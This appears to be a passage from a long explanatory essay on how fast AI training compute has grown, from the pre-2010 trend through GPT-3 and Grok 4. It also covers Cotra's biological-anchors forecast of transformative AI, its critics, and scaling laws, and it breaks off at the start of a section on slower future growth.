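Sevilla and colleagues had suggested other reasons for the slower growth of the largest models. One was the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price. The shortage came too late to explain a break in 2018, though it could have prolonged the slowdown. They also mentioned limited budgets, unpublished models, and the difficulty of dividing a very large model among many chips. Mistakes in training runs this large are also expensive. GPT-3's developers found an error in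 how they had filtered the training data, but could not afford to train the model again.

The slowdown was modest compared with the acceleration around 2010. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, up from 1.48-fold a year before 2010.

### How much the new growth rate moved the dates

By early 2010, the old trend in training compute had reached 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Reaching 10²³ FLOP, roughly AlphaStar's level, would take another 28.9 doublings.

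| Doubling time | Wait from 2010 | Expected date | Delay if the target is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3 months (trend before 2010) | 51 years | 2061 | 5.9 years |
| 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues) | 14 years | 2023 | 1.6 years |
| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 8 years | 2018 | 11 months |

Replacing the old doubling time with 5.7 months brings the date forward by almost 38 years. At the old rate, the forecaster would have had to lower the target by a factor of more than two million to move the date that far. No plausible revision of the target was that large. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed was 200 times Moravec's, and at the old rate that difference changes the date by less than 14 years.

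The later dispute over doubling times had smaller effects. OpenAI's rate and that of Sevilla and colleagues give dates between five and six years apart. When growth slowed in 2018 from 6.9-fold to 4.2-fold a year, the time needed for a thousandfold increase rose from 3.6 to 4.8 years.

The change around 2010 was also hard to recognise at the time. AlexNet used about 800 times as much compute as the old trend would predict for its date, but so did Samuel's checkers program in 1959, and the trend continued for another fifty years. Only a run of later systems could show that the doubling time had changed. OpenAI published its measurement in May 2018, about eight years after the change and around the time frontier growth slowed again.

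## 2020 to 2026: how large frontier training runs have become

Between May 2020 and July 2025, the training compute of the largest known AI model rose about 1,600-fold, or 10.7 doublings, from OpenAI's GPT-3 to xAI's Grok 4. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for these two models and some of the largest in between.

| Release | Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Doublings since GPT-3 |
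|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 10.1 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 9.4 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 10.7 |

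A 2026 summary of findings by Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

Some of these figures are rough. In a separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, a third more than in the table, and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, less than a third of the table's figure. The low figure for GPT-4.5 seems to come from its scores on standard tests. Epoch AI fits a curve relating test scores to training compute for models whose compute is known, then uses it to estimate the compute of other models. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

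Hardware evidence supports the higher figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilization, that is between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Measured in doublings, 2.1 × 10²⁶ is near the middle of that range.

Errors of this size affect the estimated growth rate less over five years than over one. Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If the Grok 4 estimate is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, growth was between 3.4-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

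### The models behind the fivefold trend

According to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's trends page, the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, or doubling times of 6 to 4.6 months.

This figure covers language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out, so a model that qualified in 2020 would be far too small to qualify in 2025. In its model database, Epoch AI defines frontier models more loosely, as the ten largest at release. However, it found in 2024 that growth rates stayed fairly stable for any cut-off between the single largest model and the top 20.

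The starting year matters more. Between June 2017 and May 2024, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year, almost double the current annual multiple. Language models started out much smaller than the largest game-playing and image systems and caught up with the frontier around mid-2020. Growth among the ten largest language models then slowed to about fivefold a year. Extending the 9.5-fold rate would give 3.1 years for the next thousandfold increase, instead of 4.3 years at the fivefold rate.

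The computing power used to train the leading companies' largest models grew at similar rates. In the same 2024 analysis, it grew about fivefold a year for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about sevenfold a year for Meta, over periods of seven to twelve years. The ranges around these figures are wide, such as threefold to tenfold a year for OpenAI.

Compute grew only 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. It used almost three times as much compute as any earlier model in Epoch AI's table. Measuring from GPT-3 therefore gives a lower growth rate than fitting a line to several models per year.

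### Predicting later models from GPT-3

In 2024, Epoch AI tested its growth rates for training compute, fourfold and fivefold a year, by projecting from GPT-3 to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It also noted that a forecaster with only pre-GPT-3 data would have had to allow for anything from threefold to sevenfold growth, because compute was then growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models as a whole and 6.9-fold for frontier models. The table adds projections at threefold and sevenfold growth and extends all four to Grok 4.

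| Yearly growth from GPT-3 | March 2023 | December 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Fourfold | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Fivefold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Sevenfold | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual model | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the fourfold and fivefold projections, but this is a weak test because Epoch AI derived those rates partly from data on the two models. The range from threefold to sevenfold is a fairer test. It contains GPT-4, but its upper end is ten times its lower end by March 2023. A forecaster using this range in 2020 would have expected a model of GPT-4's size some time between summer 2022 and spring 2024.

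Grok 4 is a better test of the narrower range because it came out a year after Epoch AI published the rates. Its training compute also falls between the fourfold and fivefold projections, though much closer to the fourfold one.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute grows when developers use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these, using models released since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest at release. The doubling times in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's growth factors.

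| Source of growth | Growth factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Doubling time | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 16 months | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 20 months | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 24 months | 27% |

Faster chips alone would have doubled training compute every two years, the pace of Moore's law. The remaining 73% of the growth came from using more chips and running them for longer.

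The three factors multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, but training compute in the same sample grew 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. Developers may publish how long a run took without saying how many chips it used, so each trend covers a somewhat different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Better utilization may also have contributed, since it seems to have improved by a factor of 1.1 a year. That would raise the product from 3.6 to 4.0, but only 22 models had a utilization estimate.

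None of these totals reaches fivefold, because the sample differs from the one behind the headline trend. It includes the ten largest models of any kind instead of the five largest language models, and it starts in 2018, when frontier growth had just slowed. Using more chips accounted for 48% of the growth among the five largest models, compared with 40% among the ten largest.

Longer runs contribute more to the growth in training compute than they did in the 2010s. Between AlexNet in 2012 and Google's Neural Architecture Search in 2016, longer runs accounted for 19% of the doublings, and using more chips accounted for 70%. Since 2020, training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models. At that rate, runs become more than five times as long in five years, and developers cannot keep extending them this quickly for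 many more years.

### Checking the growth rate against costs

Training costs provide a second check on the fivefold figure. Epoch AI estimates that they have risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute.

The match is partly luck, because the chip figure covers only 2023 onward. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of NVIDIA chips after the H100. Epoch AI's analysis of run lengths used an older estimate of 1.35-fold a year, which gives a product of 4.7, still within the range of fourfold to sixfold.

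The same calculation can be made for GPT-3 and Grok 4 alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. The outside estimate for GPT-3 is $4.6 million, so costs rose 109-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar rose 15-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, so rising costs account for a little under two thirds of the doublings. This is only a rough check, because different people made the two cost estimates by different methods, but here too spending contributed more than cheaper computation.

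If developers had kept their budgets at GPT-3's level and relied on chip performance per dollar doubling every 20.9 months, they would have reached Grok 4's training compute at the end of 2038, more than 13 years after xAI did.

### When the old trend would have reached Grok 4

The trend for 1952 to 2010 starts at 3 × 10⁴ operations and doubles every 21.3 months. To get from there to Grok 4:

log₂(5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10⁴)) = 73.8 doublings

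73.8 × 21.3 months = 131 years

On that trend, training compute would reach Grok 4's level in 2083. The full increase actually took about 73 years. The first 32.6 doublings took the 58 years to 2010, and the remaining 41.2 took only 15.5 years. If the old doubling time was really 17.0 or 29.3 months, the ends of the range that Sevilla and colleagues found, training compute would reach Grok 4's level in 2068 or 2111.

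Comparing a fitted average with a record-holder exaggerates the delay, as it did with the earlier date for GPT-4. Among the 22 models from 2025 that Epoch AI lists, the median used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 125 times as much. A fair comparison goes either from the fitted trend to that median or from an earlier record-holder to Grok 4. The table shows both, always with a doubling time of 21.3 months.

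| Start | End | Doublings | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend, 1952 | Grok 4 | 73.8 | 2083 |
| Fitted trend, 2010 | Median model of 2025 | 34.2 | 2070 |
| Samuel's checkers program, 1959 | Grok 4 | 60.0 | 2066 |
| TD-Gammon, 1992 | Grok 4 | 44.7 | 2071 |
| Largest language model of June 2007 | Grok 4 | 28.4 | 2057 |

The fairer comparisons give dates 12 to 26 years earlier. Even the earliest date is 32 years after Grok 4's release, and it is calculated from a model already far above the trend for its time.

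### Missing estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's table of training compute ends in September 2025. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept growing fivefold each year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early November 2026, eight times Grok 4's level. No public estimate from Epoch AI is close to that figure.

The fivefold trend probably includes few models from 2026. Epoch AI writes that the trend line has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At fivefold a year, that takes 5.7 years, so the line seems to end in late 2025 or early 2026, and the fivefold rate is an extrapolation for most of 2026.

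The 16 months without a known new record are only slightly longer than earlier gaps. GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra each held the record for about 14 months. Growth resumed both times, and training Grok 3 took seven times as much compute as training Gemini Ultra.

Developers had enough hardware for a larger run. Lee calculated how many GPT-4-sized runs the largest data centre could complete in a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, 2025). Twenty such runs total 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so in December 2025 one site could match Grok 4's training compute in five or six weeks. Colossus 2 in Memphis has since become the largest data centre, and Epoch AI puts its capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 30% utilization, the whole site could match Grok 4 in 13 days and reach 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. A developer may have used a site like this for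 one large run, or divided it among experiments, smaller models and customers.

Outsiders also find it harder to estimate training compute for the newest kind of model, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Part of their test scores comes from the extra computation they do while answering, so a curve that relates scores to training compute does not apply to them. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it thinks each probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

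According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), its data leave out models that companies have never revealed, but the public probably knows about the largest ones. The paper's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The table that ends in September 2025 lists three such models.

### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT model from OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor until GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Continuing it would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI has no exact figure for GPT-5 but thinks it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

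The reason has to do with the two stages of training. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. In post-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found methods for reasoning models that made extra post-training far more useful. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

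In Epoch AI's example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could do equally well with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training is such a small part of the total that tripling it would add only $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling the original pre-training budget.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, high-quality training problems and time than OpenAI had. Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI improved a smaller model as far as it could and released that.

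GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Their compute grew less than 1.55-fold a year, close to the 1.48-fold annual growth of the decades before 2010, while that of the largest models kept growing about fivefold a year. An accurate forecast of the largest run therefore may not help much in predicting how much compute the most capable models will need.

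Epoch AI did not expect the pattern to last. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and developers could then keep increasing it only by increasing the total. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said that shortages of good pre-training text and suitable post-training problems, among other things, could prove it wrong.

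### Compute outside the final run

Training compute excludes the work developers do before the final run, such as testing ideas at smaller scales, generating training data and training models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went to final runs.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D spending on compute | Share for final runs |
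|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used training compute to estimate what each of their models cost. They divided the model's FLOP by the speed the chips probably achieved to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The estimates are uncertain. One video model, which accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

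These figures are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of actual operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look for errors.

Companies also need compute for inference, running finished models for users. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, and final training runs made up about 7% of its compute spending that year. By 2025, inference took up roughly half of OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's total capacity grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million, while the compute used in the largest training run to date grew tenfold.

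If the final training run always takes a tenth of a developer's research compute, the total is ten times as large as the run but grows at the same rate. If the run's share fell from 20% to 10% over five years while training compute grew fivefold a year, research compute would have grown 5.7-fold a year. The three companies' figures cover about one year each, so they don't show whether the share has fallen.

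It is also unclear where the final run begins. A developer can use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the large one. Different answers to this question may explain why the two estimates for AlphaGo Zero are so far apart.

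## 2020 to 2026: turning a compute target into a date

Moravec and Kurzweil dated human-level AI by asking when hardware would match the speed of the brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra instead asked when a developer could afford to train such a system. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which Cotra meant a model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety, had asked Cotra, a senior researcher there, for a forecast.

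### Six estimates of the training compute needed

Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and assumed it performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Her six "anchors" are different estimates of how much computation it takes to produce such a brain or something equally capable.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain does while growing up. In a billion seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times GPT-3's training compute. Cotra multiplied it by 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. She estimated that GPT-3 had learned from about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.

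The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each performing 10,000 FLOP/s, about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more anchors start from a neural network that performs ten times as many operations as the brain for each second of experience. Its training compute is

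training compute = FLOP per second of experience × horizon length × number of examples

The number of examples depends on the number of parameters, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but learning to acquire a complex skill over months might require examples that last for months. Cotra used typical horizons of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

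The genome anchor also assumes long examples but needs far fewer of them, because the model has only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a model this compact with 2020 methods.

Cotra then lowered the probability of targets that companies could already afford. If 10²³ FLOP, roughly AlphaStar's training compute, were enough, someone would probably have built a transformative model and profited from it. She ruled out anything smaller and gave less weight to targets up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This raised the median for the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸ FLOP.

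The evolution anchor is 10¹³ times higher than that, or 43 doublings away. Those doublings take 77 years at one every 21.3 months, but 19 years at one every 5.2 months.

### When supply meets the requirement

For the supply side, Cotra projected how much developers would spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The last trend makes each operation count for more, so forecasters often combine it with the other two:

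effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

If today's algorithms need a tenth of the operations that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms.

She assumed that the largest run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Computation per dollar would double every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency every two to three years, according to Epoch AI's account of the report.

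A simplified calculation shows how these assumptions produce dates. If efficiency doubles every two and a half years from 2025, effective compute grows by 1.3 doublings, or about 2.5-fold, a year. Spending reaches its limit in about 2042 if the US economy starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year. Growth in effective compute then falls to 0.84 doublings a year. The table uses Cotra's weights, as Epoch AI reports them.

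| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Year affordable in the simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 15% | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2043 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2047 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 20% | 2060 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2072 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. The weights, added from the top, reach the halfway point in the medium-horizon row, at 2047. Her full model gave a median of 2052, partly because its trends slow gradually instead of continuing at full speed until they hit a limit. In that model, the probability of transformative AI was 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

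These probabilities depend heavily on the growth rates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaced some of Cotra's inputs with estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Her model then gave about a 35% chance by 2070, well below the 47% she had found for 2050. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a much lower median probability for 2070, 3.75%.

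### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's answer

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He saw no reason why the brain's computation should determine how much an AI needs, since the two might work in very different ways. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares this to aviation, where no steady trend in efficiency would capture the change from 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, to 1920, when people could.

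Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones, so AI would probably arrive sooner.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that the anchors are for "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force approach, and a better method could only make AI arrive sooner. The date when brute force becomes affordable is therefore a rough latest date, which Epoch AI calls a "soft upper bound". Karnofsky found the forecast more informative than any other on transformative AI, but in his summary he also counted its many uncertain assumptions against it.

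This answers Yudkowsky's point about new methods, but only if at least one anchor is high enough and the growth in computing continues. Even the evolution anchor may be too low, because it includes the computation done by animals' brains but leaves out their environment, which a developer trying to repeat evolution would also have to simulate.

An upper bound on the arrival date is also less useful the further it is from the actual date. Someone preparing for transformative AI needs to know whether to expect it in 2030 or 2050, and an upper bound of 2050 is consistent with both.

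### The forecast compared with 2020 to 2025

Cotra projected 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute for 2025, close to the about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Grok 4 used. Her estimates of spending and compute per dollar were further off, but the errors partly cancelled out. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, half her figure, and each dollar bought about 10¹⁸ FLOP, two and a half times as much as she had assumed.

The larger error was in algorithmic progress. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up its own development, and in 2025 John Crox compared its assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Astral Codex Ten applies his comparison to both forecasts. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured rate was 3.0. That difference accounts for about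 three quarters of the shortfall, measured in doublings. Most of the rest came from assuming that training runs would stay the same length.

A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 5.4 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 2.9 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the expected arrival of human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra wrote that, of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained image-recognition programs from different years until each matched AlexNet. Matching it took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had aimed directly at that test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress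 toward a transformative model.

Her caution explains only part of the error. A halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold improvement a year, still far below 3.0. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on the supply trends. The distribution for the requirement spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, but according to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed the forecast.

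Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had noticed a related weakness in 2022. Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide probability distribution but entered the main growth rates as single numbers, so her results looked more certain than they were. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now considered typical on Astral Codex Ten.

The retrospective's test of the anchors is less convincing. It rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience each training example needs, and a finished model may handle much longer tasks. If models trained mostly to predict the next word can do hours-long tasks, that is some evidence for a short horizon.

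### How fast effective compute is growing

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling every 3.1 months. Better algorithms then account for 41% of the doublings. Their share was smaller for 2012 to 2019. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency accounts for less than a quarter of the doublings when combined with the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that OpenAI found. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes the 44-fold gain as more likely an underestimate than an overestimate.

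The anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so algorithmic progress since then counts toward reaching them. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it rose 243-fold between July 2020 and July 2025, which would put Grok 4's effective compute at 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The next table projects that figure forward at 15-fold growth a year.

| Anchor | Cotra's growth rates (simplified) | 15-fold a year from Grok 4 |
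|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2036 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2043 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2047 | 2030 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2060 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2072 | 2035 |

With the same compute requirement, the faster rates bring the medium-horizon date forward by 17 years, to agree with Crox's date of 2030. By this calculation, developers passed the lifetime anchor in early 2025 with Grok 3. Nothing comparable to the Industrial Revolution followed, which supports the low weight Cotra gave that anchor.

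The last two dates are hard to believe because they require the cost of a run to keep growing 3.5-fold a year. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million, the cost would reach Cotra's limit of 1% of US output in about 2030. If spending then grew only as fast as the economy, the long-horizon anchor would move to 2035 and the evolution anchor to 2039.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more than estimates of training compute. The figure of about threefold a year mainly covers pre-training. Epoch AI has also given a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold. Estimates of "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model, range from 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

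| Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time of effective compute, with training compute growing 5-fold | Wait for 1,000 times | Wait with training compute growing 1.48-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 5.2 months | 4.3 years | 17.7 years |
| 3-fold | 3.1 months | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.4 months | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.9 months | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 50-fold | 1.5 months | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
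| 60-fold | 1.5 months | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |

At the recent growth rate of training compute, the full range of efficiency estimates changes the date of a thousandfold increase by about three years. The range matters far more at the pre-2010 growth rate, where even a threefold efficiency gain per year would cut the wait from almost 18 years to less than five. Slow hardware growth alone would then no longer mean waiting for decades.

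The high catch-up figures probably shouldn't go into a forecast of the frontier, though. The first model to reach a given score may have used far more compute than it needed, which makes its successors look very efficient. Later developers can also learn from a model that already exists. Neither effect applies when building a model more capable than any before it.

Multiplying the two growth factors also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute on every task and at every scale. The large differences between tasks suggest otherwise, so effective compute is less precise than training compute. A forecaster who uses it should state the base year and the task used to measure the efficiency gain.

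### Fixed requirements and logarithmic returns

Cotra's anchors set a fixed compute target for transformative AI, like the volume of Lake Michigan in Drum's analogy, so progress toward it depends on absolute gains in compute. But if performance rises with the logarithm of compute, each doubling improves it by about the same amount.

Research on scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and performance, supports logarithmic returns for language prediction. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss. As Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, set out, the part of the loss that training can remove follows

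L = A × C^(−α)

where C is effective training compute and A and α are constants fitted to data. To halve L, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/α). With the constants from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, that factor is about 90, or 6.5 doublings. Each halving takes the same multiple of compute, however low the loss already is.

The same law can still produce what looks like a sudden arrival. Suppose an answer consists of T tokens and every one has to be right. If errors are independent, Fogelson and colleagues show that the chance of a correct answer is roughly

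success rate = e^(−L × T)

For small losses, L × T is the expected number of errors in the answer. The table starts with a task on which the model averages 16 errors. The table ignores algorithmic progress so that only training compute matters.

| Training compute | Expected errors | Success rate | Years at one doubling every 21.3 months | Years at one doubling every 5.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
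| 1 | 16 | 0.00001% | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 8 | 0.03% | 12 | 3 |
| 8,100 | 4 | 2% | 23 | 6 |
| 730,000 | 2 | 14% | 35 | 8 |
| 66 million | 1 | 37% | 46 | 11 |
| 5.9 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 58 | 14 |

On the old trend, someone who counted only a model's correct answers would see almost nothing for more than 20 years, even though the same model's errors would halve every 12 years from the start.

After the steep part, the success rate flattens because it can't exceed 100%, so test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the error rate keeps falling by equal proportions as compute grows, so a user who needs 99.9% reliability rather than 99% still benefits from more compute after the score has almost stopped rising.

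The paper compares two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be right more often, so the benefit of more compute runs out as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks at an acceptable error rate, and task length has no upper limit.

Overall progress can also be steady when each task requires a fixed amount of compute. If those requirements are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, every doubling makes about the same number of tasks possible. Progress across all tasks then looks regular, even though any single task becomes possible suddenly after a long wait. Forecasting the date of transformative AI therefore requires judging whether it depends on one especially demanding task or on many tasks of varying difficulty.

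### What Epoch AI's capability index adds

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, so the index has gained about six points per doubling.

The index's steady rise fits logarithmic returns to compute much better than linear ones. If the index rose in proportion to compute, each year's gain would be five times the previous one, so a gain of 14 points would be followed by a gain of 70.

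However, the line is straight partly because of how the scale is built. Researchers construct an index of this kind, as Fogelson and colleagues describe, by assuming that each test score follows an S-shaped curve in some underlying ability, then working out the ability that best explains all the scores. This puts models in a sensible order, but it doesn't show that a gain from 140 to 150 points is worth as much as one from 150 to 160. Stretching the upper end of the scale would keep the same order but turn the line into a curve.

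Two years of frontier data also aren't enough to separate the effect of compute from that of other factors that grew exponentially, such as spending and algorithmic efficiency. The index would rise in a straight line if it depended on the logarithm of any one of them. Many of the best-performing models used much less training compute than the largest, so six points per doubling isn't a measured effect of adding compute.

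Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, less than half the frontier rate. A forecaster would expect a 42-point gain to take seven years at the slower rate but three at the frontier rate.

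## After 2026: how slower growth would lengthen the wait

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 400 times the training compute of Grok 4, the largest known model. If training compute grows fivefold a year, reaching that scale takes 3.7 years. Several of the trends behind that rate may weaken before then. The table shows the wait under slower growth, counted from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

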